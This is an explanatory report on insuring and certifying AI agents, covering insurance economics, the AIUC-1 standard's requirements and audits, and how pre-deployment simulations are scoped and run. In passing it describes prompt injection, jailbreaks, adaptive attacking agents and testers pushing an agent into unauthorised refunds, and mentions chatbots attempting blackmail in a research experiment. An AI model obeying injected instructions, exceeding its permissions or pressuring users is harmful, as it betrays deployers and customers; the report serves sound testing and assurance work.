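# Insuring and certifying AI agents: what testing before deployment can and cannot promise

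## How AI agents are insured, and why insurers want them tested

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that plans and acts through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Besides explaining how refunds work, as a chatbot can, an agent can look up a customer's order, decide whether the customer qualifies and send the money. Businesses use agents for customer service, lending, debt collection and software development, and a small group of firms now sells insurance against losses from the agents' mistakes. Some of these firms first run the agent through simulated tests, sometimes thousands of them. In each test, the agent handles a staged conversation or task with invented users, data or tools, while testers record and grade what it does. The results help determine whether a company can buy a policy for the agent, and at what price.

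### Who loses money when an agent errs

Up to three companies are involved in building and using an agent. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the foundation model, the general-purpose model the agent runs on. A vendor builds the agent around that model and sells it. A deployer uses the agent in its own business. A bank that builds its own agent is both vendor and deployer.

Suppose a furniture retailer buys a customer-service agent from a software vendor for $60,000 a year. The retailer does not accept returns of made-to-measure sofas, but over one weekend the agent tells 200 customers that they can return one within 60 days. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Each customer relies on it and pays $3,000 for a sofa, and a month later all 200 ask for their money back. If the retailer refuses, the customers are left with sofas they do not want,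 and some will sue. If it refunds them, by choice or by court order, it loses about $600,000, because hardly anyone will buy a sofa made to fit someone else's living room.

The retailer's contract with the vendor determines how much of that sum it can recover. In Exame's *Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA* (2026), Jesús Santos, co-founder of the San Francisco startup Harbor, says that vendors commonly cap their liability at the value of twelve months of the contract. On those terms, the vendor pays $60,000 and the retailer bears the other $540,000. Santos sells insurance to deployers, so he has reason to stress their exposure. He also acknowledges that the cap varies by contract and that he does not know what terms the model providers give their largest customers.

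The sofa case is a liability loss, because the money goes to outsiders with a claim against the business. An agent can also harm its deployer directly, for instance by deleting the order database, which insurers call a first-party loss. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that vendors, deployers and foundation model providers all need cover for both kinds. The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures agents. His many co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, who do not necessarily all endorse every claim in the report.

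### How insurance works

An insurer collects a fixed payment, the premium, and in return pays for the losses the policy covers, up to the policy limit. To set the premium, it starts with the expected loss, which is the average number of claims per year times their average cost. Suppose an insurer covers 100 retailers like the one above, two of them make a claim in an average year, and the average claim is $500,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year, or $10,000 per retailer. The insurer might charge each retailer $14,000, with the extra $4,000 paying for its staff, its profit and the capital it must hold against a bad year.

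That calculation works only if the retailers are about equally risky. Suppose 50 of them run careful agents with a 1% yearly chance of a claim, and 50 run careless ones with a 3% chance. The expected total is still two claims a year, but a careful retailer has an expected loss of $5,000 and a careless one $15,000. At a single premium of $14,000, the careful firms pay nearly three times their expected loss, and many will leave. If they all leave, the insurer collects $14,000 from each remaining firm and expects to pay out $15,000. This is called adverse selection, in which an insurer that cannot tell good risks from bad ones ends up insuring mostly the bad ones.

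Moral hazard arises when policyholders take less care because they are insured. A retailer may let its agent approve larger refunds, or stop having staff read the transcripts, because the insurer will pay for the mistakes. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists the usual defences: insurers make a safety standard a condition of cover, charge safer customers less, audit or monitor policyholders, and refuse claims from those who broke the policy's terms.

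Insurers also face accumulation risk, the danger that something policyholders share will cause many claims at once. If 40 of the 100 agents run on one foundation model, and an update to that model leads them all to promise refunds that do not exist, the insurer faces 40 claims at once. At $500,000 each, they total $20 million, more than fourteen years of premiums from the whole group. Trout and his co-authors report that three providers account for over 80% of foundation model deployments, so this risk is serious for agents.

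Several kinds of firm are involved in insuring AI agents. The insurer pays the claims. A reinsurer insures the insurer, usually against very large claims or many claims at once. A broker helps the buyer find and negotiate a policy. A managing general agent selects and prices risks on behalf of insurers but doesn't bear the losses. This arrangement suits a new and technical line of business, in which an established insurer has money but few specialists.

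### Cover that nobody priced

The furniture retailer probably already has a general liability policy, and perhaps cyber and professional liability policies, all written before it had an agent. If such a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay for the sofas, which is known as silent coverage. Affirmative coverage explicitly includes AI losses, and its price accounts for them. An insurer that notices its silent coverage can either make it affirmative or add an exclusion, a clause that removes AI losses from the policy.

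Trout and colleagues write that "the vast majority" of the risk from agents falls under silent coverage. Insurers don't record a separate premium for this coverage, so the share can't be counted and the claim is best read as an informed judgement. It is easier to establish that the exposure is growing. They report that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, and each new agent adds to the exposure under older policies whose premiums didn't account for it. Cyber insurance went through a similar period of ambiguous policy wording, at considerable cost to insurers.

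Two surveys cited in the report suggest that underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought that their policyholders managed it adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect here, and they are probably right, but the comparison is loose. The underwriters were judging AI risk management in general, while the businesses were describing their governance of agents, which is a harder test. The businesses surveyed also may not be clients of those underwriters.

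Surveys suggest strong demand for affirmative coverage. The same report cites surveys in which over 90% of businesses wanted insurance tailored to frontier AI, and about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. But saying they want insurance doesn't commit firms to buying it, and neither figure measures what premium they would pay.

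### Why past claims are a poor guide

A car insurer sets prices mainly from its records. It counts how often drivers of a certain age in a certain area had accidents, multiplies by the average bill, and adjusts for inflation. AI agents have few past claims to count, which is usually the first difficulty people raise. Trout thinks this is a distraction because every new risk starts without a record. He points to American nuclear power in the 1970s, when insurers had very little data but estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor years. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' figure proved to be the right order of magnitude.

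The nuclear case shows that insurers can price a risk by studying how the technology works. It tells us less about risks that change quickly, because a reactor runs for decades on much the same design. Trout himself regards the speed of change as the real problem for AI. He and his co-authors say that the length of task an agent can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a claim from last year concerns a system that companies trusted with much smaller jobs. The vendor may also have replaced the foundation model since then or given the agent new tools. More claims data would not solve this, because older claims would keep becoming less useful as new ones came in.

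The size of claims may be changing as well. Trout and colleagues find that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and they contrast a 2022 case over an invented refund policy with the wrongful death suits of 2025. A handful of lawsuits cannot establish a trend in the average claim, but they are enough to make an insurer doubt that the largest loss so far indicates how large future losses could be.

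Agents also vary widely. Two retailers of similar size may use the same foundation model, one for an agent that only answers questions and the other for an agent that can refund $5,000 without human approval. Averaging their claims would misstate the risk of both. An insurer that sorts businesses only by size and sector will charge these two the same premium, which invites the adverse selection described above.

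According to Trout, cyber insurers still have trouble pricing individual policyholders, but cyber insurance is profitable overall because company size, scale of deployment and economic sector predict losses well enough across many policyholders. An insurer of agents might also stay profitable using these crude measures. But it would have no way to reward care, because a vendor that spent a year making its agent safer would pay the same premium as a similar vendor that did nothing.

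### Tests in place of a claims record

An AI agent is unusually easy for an insurer to examine because the insurer can run it. A tester can put an agent through 5,000 difficult conversations at modest cost and without harming a customer, whereas nobody can stage that many house fires to see how a building performs. Some of these tests are red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. Trout argues that such testing makes data easier to obtain for AI than it was for nuclear plants. Insurers must also estimate what a failure would cost, which is partly familiar because they already know the price of an intellectual property lawsuit or a public relations scandal.

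Tests yield a failure rate, the share of cases in which the agent does something that the standard or the policy counts as harmful. The insurer uses this rate in place of the missing record of past failures. It combines the rate with estimates of how much the deployer will use the agent and what a typical failure costs, and so calculates that agent's expected loss before there have been any claims. Trout and colleagues call such scores "quasi-actuarial data" and compare them with penetration testing in cyber insurance, where specialists attack a client's systems to find weak points.

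The "quasi" matters because a claims record, though imperfect, shows what real customers lost, while a test score shows only what happened in situations the testers thought of. The insurer has to assume that those situations resemble the ones the agent will meet. When the vendor changes the agent, test results go out of date as fast as claims do, but the insurer can order a new test straight away, whereas new claims arrive only after new losses. Harbor relies less on staged tests. Santos told Exame that the client hands over details of the agent's model, tools, data and permissions, together with logs of its past decisions and of what it does in operation. These logs come from actual use, so they don't exist for an agent that has yet to start work.

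Besides helping an insurer set prices, testing can show which agents are unsafe, so that the insurer can refuse to cover them or charge more. This limits adverse selection, and testing again during the policy can help limit moral hazard. Whether insurers will do this is disputed. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff have argued that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make firms safer. Trout replies that insurers have done so for fire, electricity and cars, but agrees that it will not happen by default. Much of the disagreement is about whether an insurer can tell safe agents from unsafe ones cheaply enough to act on the difference, and the case for pre-deployment testing assumes that it can.

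### The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

AIUC has built its business on that belief. It launched publicly on 23 July 2025. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, profiles its three founders. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, was the first product and go-to-market hire at Anthropic in 2022. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, previously founded a consumer underwriting business. Rajiv Dattani led insurance work as a partner at McKinsey and then served as chief operating officer of METR, a research non-profit that evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

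The company started with a $15 million seed round led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, with backers including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. According to Kvist, Friedman had seen the problem himself when GitHub launched its coding assistant Copilot and customers hesitated because of the intellectual property risk. The evidence for a second round comes from two second-hand accounts, so its amount is less certain than that of the 2025 seed round. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's post of 22 September, puts it at $40 million and cites an interview with Kvist. The Italian site TecnoAndroid gives about €34 million for the latest round and €47 million for all funding to date. At roughly $1.17 to the euro, these are $40 million and $55 million, which is consistent with Neely's figure and the $15 million seed round.

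AIUC maintains a standard for AI agents, audits agents against it, and sells liability insurance to vendors and their customers. The standard, AIUC-1, draws on existing frameworks and adds safeguards specific to agents. The company compares it with SOC 2, the security audit that software startups use to reassure corporate buyers (Insurance Journal, 2025). The audits test agents by trying to make them fail, and AIUC told Reinsurance News that the cost and availability of cover depend on the results. Kvist likens the scheme to car insurance, where drivers get a better rate for having airbags, and says that independent bodies rather than Toyota should do the crash tests. AIUC is independent of the vendors in that sense, but it earns money from the standard, the audit and the policy.

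Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* quotes the claim by the startup (AIUC) that "the world's most trusted insurers" back its cover of up to $50 million in losses. AIUC thus does the work of a managing general agent, and if its tests misjudge an AI agent, insurers that relied on its assessment pay much of the resulting loss.

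## What the AIUC-1 standard requires

An insurer that accepts an AIUC-1 certificate relies on a list of 51 requirements, and on AIUC's judgement that the vendor has met those that apply to its agent. The version of 15 July 2026 is part of AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. Each requirement has a letter for its area and a number. Eight concern data and privacy (A), ten security (B), twelve safety (C), four reliability (D), fifteen accountability (E) and two society (F).

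Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures that a vendor should or may take. By a simple count, the July text contains about 120 "should" measures and 65 "may" measures. AIUC groups them into numbered controls and marks each control as mandatory or supplemental. For instance, requirement D003 restricts the tools an agent can use, but its control for human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) is supplemental, so an agent can be certified even if nobody checks the refunds it sends. Some whole requirements are optional too, including a system that flags risky outputs for human review (C007) and a way for users to stop or redirect the agent (C009).

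### The six areas

The data and privacy requirements govern what information the agent can reach and disclose. A001 requires a policy on customer data, covering whether the vendor trains models on it, how long the vendor keeps it and what rights customers have. The vendor must also enforce the policy through technical settings, such as automatic deletion after a fixed period. A003 limits the agent to the data its task needs. The furniture retailer's agent should be able to open the order of the customer it is serving, but not the whole customer file. An auditor can check this from the access settings.

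For security, B001 requires the vendor to have outside testers attack the agent at least every quarter. Their methods include prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker. The vendor must then assign someone to fix each weakness they find by a set date. B006 requires technical limits that confine the agent to approved services, and alerts when it tries to go beyond them. Configuration files and logs can serve as evidence of both the limits and the alerts. B007 requires the vendor to review at least quarterly who can change the agent's model, tools or settings, and to keep a record of the changes.

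Much of the safety area depends on C001, which requires the vendor to write a risk taxonomy, a list of the harms its agent could cause, graded by severity. C003 requires safeguards such as filters against offensive, biased or deceptive outputs, and C010 requires outside testers to check at least every three months whether the agent still produces them. C004 and C011 similarly require safeguards and outside testing for outputs on subjects outside the agent's job, such as healthcare advice from a furniture retailer's agent. C012 requires outside testing for any other high-risk outputs in the vendor's taxonomy. A vendor that leaves a harm off its list may therefore avoid being tested for it, although C001 calls for vendors to align the list with external frameworks.

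The reliability requirements come in two pairs, one on hallucination (D001 and D002) and one on tool calls (D003 and D004). AIUC illustrates the second pair with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on the rate or value of its transactions, and the records of its tool calls. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its job. If the vendor sets a refund limit of $500 and a tester gets the agent to refund $5,000, the limit does not work, even if the vendor documented it well.

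Accountability has the most requirements of any area, and vendors can satisfy nearly all of them with documents and records. E004 requires the vendor to list the changes to its agent that need formal approval and name a person accountable for each. These include switching to a new foundation model, and AIUC suggests also including any change that raises or lowers test performance by 10%. E006 requires the vendor to assess its foundation model provider before relying on it. E015 requires logs of the agent's inputs, processing steps and outputs, which an insurer will need to investigate a claim.

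The two society requirements concern misuse of the agent for cyber attacks (F001) and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (F002). For both, the core evidence is the foundation model developer's own test results, and monitoring by the vendor is supplemental. Relying on those results is reasonable because the dangerous knowledge comes mostly from the foundation model and few vendors could test for it, but they describe the model before the vendor added tools and instructions. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that assessing only the foundation model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is adequately controlled.

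### Documents, settings and tests

According to *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki at ai-era.pages.dev, the standard's first revision of 2026 sorted evidence into four kinds: legal, operational, technical and third-party. Legal evidence includes data policies, and operational evidence includes records of quarterly reviews. Technical evidence comes from the system itself. For example, *Prevent output vulnerabilities*, on myctrl.tools, lists a screenshot of code or configuration as typical evidence for C006, which deals with security vulnerabilities in the agent's outputs. Third-party evidence includes reports by outside testers.

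Only six of the 51 requirements call for outsiders to test how the agent behaves:

- B001, resistance to attack
- C010, harmful outputs
- C011, outputs outside the agent's job
- C012, other high-risk outputs from the vendor's taxonomy
- D002, hallucination
- D004, tool calls

Vendors also run some tests themselves. C002 requires internal testing before deployment, with a named person's approval, and B004 includes simulated attacks on the interfaces outsiders use to reach the agent. For most other requirements, the vendor shows that it has a policy, a procedure or a technical safeguard. A screenshot can show that a filter was switched on, but not how many harmful answers the filter misses.

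Counting the requirements understates the amount of testing. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, reports 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, all for a handful of requirements. These tests are most relevant to how often the agent will fail. Documents also matter to an insurer because they affect how much a failure costs. A vendor with good logs and a rehearsed plan can stop a faulty agent sooner than one that first has to work out who is in charge.

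### Hallucination from start to finish

Suppose the vendor of the furniture retailer's agent wants an AIUC-1 certificate. Under C001, the vendor lists false statements about returns as a risk in its taxonomy and rates their severity. This choice affects the outside test, because testers following D002 base their scope and methods on the taxonomy.

D001 requires safeguards against hallucination. The first is a check that the agent's answers are grounded in a reliable source. Prediction Guard, a company that sells such checks, says they compare an output with trusted data before it reaches other systems. In the sofa case, the agent drafts a reply saying the customer has 60 days to return the sofa. A second program compares the draft with the retailer's returns policy, finds that they conflict and blocks the reply. Prediction Guard quotes AIUC as wanting "code or configuration showing groundedness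 validation" as evidence for this control (D001.1).

D001 also covers citations for factual claims (D001.2) and, as a supplemental measure, labels on uncertain answers (D001.3). None of these safeguards is complete. Prediction Guard says the grounding check is probabilistic, so it will sometimes pass a false answer or block a true one. The check also depends on its source document. If the retailer changed its returns policy last week and nobody updated the document, the check will pass an outdated answer.

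C002 requires the vendor to test the agent before launch. AIUC gives structured hallucination testing as one example. The vendor must also record the problems it finds, assess the risk they pose and have an accountable person approve the release.

Under D002, outside testers then examine the agent for hallucinations. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of the D002 entry, lists this testing as mandatory for agents that generate text or voice. The testers must be qualified and independent, and must repeat the tests at least every three months. Their report must describe the risks they tested, their methods and their findings, and track what the vendor is doing about each problem and by when.

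Neither AIUC's July text nor that copy gives D002 a maximum failure rate, a minimum number of tests or a level of severity at which an agent fails. Read literally, D002 would allow an agent that invented answers in 3% of tests, as long as the report recorded this and the vendor had a dated plan to fix it. AIUC may be stricter in practice, since it reviews the evidence before it issues a certificate. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, says vendors fix the vulnerabilities that testing reveals before they are certified. But an insurer or buyer cannot tell from D002's text how often a certified agent may hallucinate.

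It is reasonable to set a separate pass mark for each agent. An agent that answers difficult insurance questions will fail more often than one that recites opening hours, and testers could meet any fixed rate by asking easier questions. An invented opening hour also does far less harm than an invented returns policy. But someone still has to set each mark and write it down. AIUC makes a similar recommendation to financial institutions, suggesting that their evidence could include acceptance criteria alongside the test methods, limitations and results. A buyer should therefore ask for the D002 report as well as the certificate, and check whether the testers fixed their criterion before they saw the results.

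E003 also requires a written plan for hallucinations after launch that cause customers substantial financial loss, including steps to shut down or adjust the agent and a way to tell those affected. The retailer owes $30,000 in refunds if it stops the agent after 10 sofa buyers have been misled, but $600,000 if it reacts only after 200. The vendor can meet the requirement, however, without showing how quickly anyone would notice the problem.

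### How the standard changes

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The first revision of 2026 changed 26 requirements, by ai-era.pages.dev's count, and merged two into others, so the numbers E007 and E014 are no longer used. The second focused on agents' permissions, third-party risk and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, reproduces an earlier version with 49 requirements, nine of them on security.

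The July revision added two requirements, bringing the total to 51. Both are aimed largely at coding agents, which write software and often handle passwords and access keys. A008 calls for safeguards that detect these secrets when a user pastes them into a prompt, keep them out of the generated code and store them securely when the agent needs them to reach another service. B010 covers the quality of the code. By default, the agent should use established libraries for login systems and write database queries that resist common attacks. It should also avoid risky software packages. AIUC suggests checking that each package the agent recommends exists, because a model can invent a plausible name and an attacker can then publish malicious code under it.

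Neither addition comes with its own outside test. D002 requires a check on whether the D001 safeguards against hallucination work. B010 has no such counterpart, so a vendor can satisfy it by showing safeguards that promote secure code, without independent testers measuring how often the agent writes insecure code. Testers may still cover this under C012 if the vendor lists insecure code in its risk taxonomy, so a company buying a coding agent has reason to ask whether the vendor did.

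If AIUC keeps to its quarterly schedule, the next revision is due in October 2026. A certificate lasts twelve months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a certified customer-service agent. AIUC may therefore revise the standard three or four times before a certificate expires. It advises financial institutions to record which version of the criteria an assessment used. Buyers could usefully do the same, because a coding agent that passed in May 2026 was assessed before A008 and B010 existed.

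### Who tests, who audits and who certifies

Certification takes four to eight weeks according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud and AI security, and four to ten weeks according to Fin.

1. **Scoping.** The parties settle which agent the certificate will cover and which requirements apply, given what the agent can do and where it will work.
2. **Gap assessment.** The vendor compares its existing safeguards and documents with those requirements and fills the gaps.
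3. **Audit of controls.** An auditor accredited by AIUC examines the vendor's policies and procedures. Sensiba says the auditor must also review the code, configuration and logs of the live system.
4. **Technical testing.** AIUC runs the tests of the agent, and the vendor fixes the weaknesses they reveal.
5. **Report and certificate.** The auditor assembles the evidence, evaluates it against the requirements and sends its report to AIUC, which decides whether to issue the certificate.

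After that, AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and a full reassessment follows each year.

Schellman, an American audit firm, announced in February 2026 that it had become the first authorised auditor. Sensiba's list of auditors also includes Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, and Sensiba itself has provisional accreditation. BSI, the British standards body, offers an *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that includes an Operational Controls Audit of governance, policies and processes. The vendor chooses its auditor.

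A well-known auditor such as Schellman or BSI vouches for only part of an AIUC-1 certificate. It can confirm that a vendor has a refund limit and a failure plan. By Sensiba's description, the auditor also sees the technical evidence, because it goes into the final package. But AIUC, which also runs an insurance business, designed and ran the tests that produced that evidence.

AIUC also accredits the auditors. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* contrasts this with ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, which draws its authority from established institutions. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, recognised accreditation authorities oversee the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001 to ensure those firms are competent and independent. Many AIUC-1 auditors have such credentials from other work. Schellman, for example, was the first firm that ANAB,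 an American accreditation body, accredited to certify against ISO 42001. This is good evidence that Schellman can audit, but ANAB did not assess how it audits against AIUC-1.

### The arrangement with the accountants

In October 2026 AIUC joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. A post by Schellman on 3 November describes a single examination of cyber and AI risk that the firm developed with the AICPA and AIUC and delivers itself.

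Many vendors already have a SOC 2 report, and an AIUC-1 audit requires some of the same evidence, such as who has access to which systems. Auditors can use that evidence for both in a single examination. The results of a combined examination may also reach more buyers, because corporate purchasing departments routinely ask for SOC 2 and many have never heard of AIUC-1.

The arrangement could also strengthen the standard's authority. Before then, AIUC-1 had rested on AIUC's own reputation and on the organisations and security executives who helped develop or endorsed it. Accounting firms carry out SOC 2 examinations under the AICPA's professional rules, and similar rules for AI examinations would hold the examiner to requirements set outside AIUC. How much this adds depends on what the examiner has to verify. An accountant can confirm that testers ran 5,000 conversations and that the vendor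 fixed the problems they found, but judging whether those were the right conversations to run requires someone who understands agents. Combining two examinations also does not by itself set a pass mark for hallucination.

### AIUC-1 beside other standards

A vendor may offer a buyer other credentials instead of AIUC-1 or alongside it. ISO 42001 is a management standard, so its certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work and provides little information about how often any one agent fails. NIST, the American government's standards institute, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance and issues no certificate for it. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI combines a public registry of vendors with a set of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Vendors assess themselves against these controls or hire an auditor to do so.

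| | Type | Tests of performance | Revision cycle | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Private standard with a 12-month certificate for an agent | Outside tests at least every three months | Quarterly | Safeguards (D001) and an outside test (D002), with no pass mark in the text |
| ISO 42001 | International management standard with a certificate for an organisation | The organisation chooses its own | ISO reviews its standards at least every five years | Depends on the organisation's risk assessment |
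| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance, no certificate | Recommended, with no outside check | Occasional: first version in 2023, supplement on generative AI in 2024 | The supplement suggests fact-checking and comparison with known facts |
| STAR for AI | Public registry of self-assessments and audits | Auditors check the evidence of testing | New versions of its controls, such as 1.1 | Depends on the risk assessment and audit plan |

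The NIST supplement comes closest to AIUC-1 on hallucination. myctrl.tools' *Assess the accuracy, quality, reliability, and authenticity of GAI output* reproduces the supplement's advice to compare a system's output with "known ground truth data", meaning questions to which the testers already have the answers. Its companion entry, *Deploy and document fact-checking techniques to verify the accuracy and veracity*, recommends fact-checking, especially when information comes from several sources or an unknown one. A vendor that followed this advice might test as thoroughly as an AIUC-1 vendor, but the buyer would have to trust the vendor's account or ask for the results.

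STAR for AI relies more on auditors. Under version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance tells them to verify the results of independent assessments, including tests of functionality, performance and security. The vendor's risk assessment helps determine what those assessments cover. Two vendors in the registry may therefore have done very different amounts of testing for hallucination, whereas AIUC-1 requires at least one outside test per quarter for every agent that generates text.

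The main published comparison of these standards has AIUC staff among its authors, so its judgements are worth checking against the standards themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance isn't neutral either. Sensiba names it among the organisations that helped develop AIUC-1, and the Alliance now lists AIUC-1 certifications in its STAR registry. AIUC publishes tables that match its requirements to those of ISO 42001, NIST and others. These can save a vendor from preparing the same policy twice, but a vendor with an ISO 42001 certificate still needs AIUC's outside tests to get AIUC-1 certified.

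## Choosing what to test and running the simulations

The outside tests in AIUC-1 examine an agent in one setup, and their results describe only that setup. Before testing starts, the vendor and the auditor therefore agree on which agent, model version, tools, data and uses the certificate will cover. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A vendor that mainly wants a badge for its website has a reason to start with its least risky agent. According to Schellman, however, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail.

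### What the scope should name

For the furniture retailer's agent, a useful scope would name at least the following:

- **The foundation model and its exact version.** An update by the provider can change the agent's answers overnight.
- **The system instructions**, the standing text that tells the model its job and its limits. "Never promise a refund" and "do what you can to keep the customer" produce quite different agents.
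- **The tools and permissions.** An agent that can only look up orders can mislead a customer about a refund. One that can also send refunds can lose the money by itself.
- **The data**, including the returns policy and the customer records the agent can open.
- **The languages and channels.** An agent that refuses politely in typed English may give way in spoken Spanish.

Results for a narrow scope are accurate, but they stop applying as soon as the retailer adds a tool or rewrites the agent's instructions. A broad scope, such as "our customer-service agents", still applies after those changes only because it barely specifies what the testers examined. *What to Make of AIUC-1* warns that a certificate with such a vague scope usually won't cover what the buyer uses. The buyer can check by comparing the certified configuration with its own, line by line.

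### The platform problem at ElevenLabs

That comparison is hardest for a platform, whose customers build their own agents with its software. ElevenLabs, the voice AI company, obtained its AIUC-1 certificate and an insurance policy in February 2026, after the 5,835 tests mentioned earlier. It says its platform, ElevenAgents, powers more than three million voice agents for customer support, sales, scheduling and other work. Even if each test had used a different customer's agent, more than 99% of the agents would have gone untested.

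It is reasonable to test the parts that agents share only once. ElevenLabs describes guardrails in the system instructions and real-time moderation that can end an unsafe call, and if these work for one customer, they will probably help others too. But each customer also supplies its own instructions, documents and tools. A sofa retailer and a lender may use the same moderation filter, but it won't catch an agent that says a made-to-measure sofa can be returned, or one that quotes an interest rate by phone when the lender may not. Testing the platform alone can't find these mistakes because they depend on what the customer wrote.

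ElevenLabs tells customers that agents built on its ElevenAgents platform are "up to 75%" of the way to certification, which leaves at least a quarter of the requirements to the customer. A company that builds on the platform should therefore not present the platform's certificate as its own. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its own voice agent for property enquiries in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests.

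AIUC is also experimenting with certifying a vendor's agent again for one particular deployment, such as a bank that wants to know how a voice agent handles the bank's policies and customers. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two of AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist calls this the maximum level of assurance a business can get. It is also the most expensive, because the testers have to write scenarios for a single buyer. Kvist confirmed that certification in general costs five to six figures, depending on how much there is to test.

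Less is public about the ElevenLabs policy than about the tests. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), insurers can now underwrite the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as telling a customer something incorrect. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a second-hand summary, lists data leakage, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss. AIUC's announcement names no insurer, limit or exclusions. It also doesn't specify whether a customer has to certify its own agent to benefit, which matters a great deal for three million differently configured agents.

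### From a list of harms to a set of scenarios

Once the scope is settled, the testers list the harms to look for. Kvist says AIUC starts from a database of incidents. Some are public failures, such as the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. Others are more speculative, such as chatbots trying to blackmail users in a research experiment. AIUC then sorts the incidents into a list of harms and a list of attacks. The attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's restrictions.

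Past incidents are useful test material for an insurer because their cost is at least roughly known, but they bias the tests towards failures that reached the news. A retailer's agent that gives 1% of callers the wrong delivery date may cost more over a year than a famous blunder, without ever being reported. Imagined scenarios can fill such gaps, although nobody knows how often they will happen. If the deployer has complaint records, they are a better source than either, because they show what its own customers call about.

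Next, the testers turn each harm into concrete situations and vary them. A caller can ask for a refund politely or angrily, in English or Spanish, once or six times. These variations are easy to generate, and they multiply quickly. If the testers write each of 50 basic situations in four wordings in each of three languages, make the caller either easygoing or persistent, and run every version five times, they get 6,000 tests.

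For this reason, the test counts that certified companies announce are hard to compare. ElevenLabs' count was 5,835. UiPath (2026), which makes automation software, reported more than 2,000 for a suite that includes three named products, Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot. That is fewer than 700 each if divided equally among the three. In an earlier announcement, UiPath had put AIUC-1's quarterly testing at over 1,000 scenarios. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents work for audit firms, says only that certification involves "thousands" of scenarios.

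The companies don't count in the same unit either. UiPath's release uses both "technical evaluations" and "enterprise risk scenarios", apparently for the same 2,000 tests. The auditor Sensiba (2026) writes of thousands of adversarial prompts, but a prompt may be one message, while a scenario may be a ten-minute call. ElevenLabs may have tested nearly three times as much as UiPath, or it may have counted repeats that UiPath left out. There can also be good reasons for a real difference. Limebear notes that some AIUC-1 requirements apply only to certain abilities, such as generating voice or code, so different agents need different tests. A buyer learns more from how many basic situations were tested for each harm, and how many times each was run, than from the total.

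A determined attacker changes tactics when one fails, which a fixed list of attack prompts cannot do. Help Net Security's *Vijil DART tests AI agents for security flaws and policy violations* (2026) describes a commercial product in which several attacking agents converse with the target, study its responses, adjust and try again. The product also tests the target's tools and memory. Its vendor, Vijil, claims an attack success rate 1.5 times that of its closest competitor on a public benchmark, with better results in nine of twelve kinds of task. Adaptive attacks are a sound idea, but they never run quite the same test twice, so it is harder to tell whether a better score in the next quarter comes from a safer agent or a weaker attack. Testers can keep a fixed list for comparisons over time and use adaptive attacks to look for new weaknesses.

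### Simulating the caller and the company's systems

Most scenarios need a simulated customer. In a scripted test, the customer's lines are fixed in advance. This is cheap and repeatable, but the customer can't respond when the agent asks a question the script doesn't answer. The alternative is to give a second language model a role and a goal ("you want your money back for a sofa whose colour you dislike") and let it improvise. The model can answer questions, change the subject and push back, so most of the difficult cases depend on it. Researchers have recently begun to measure whether a model playing this role behaves like a real customer.

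Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves retail and airline customers. They then compared these people with 31 language models in the same roles. The models were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, and seldom showed real frustration or left things unclear. Agents succeeded more often with the models than with people.

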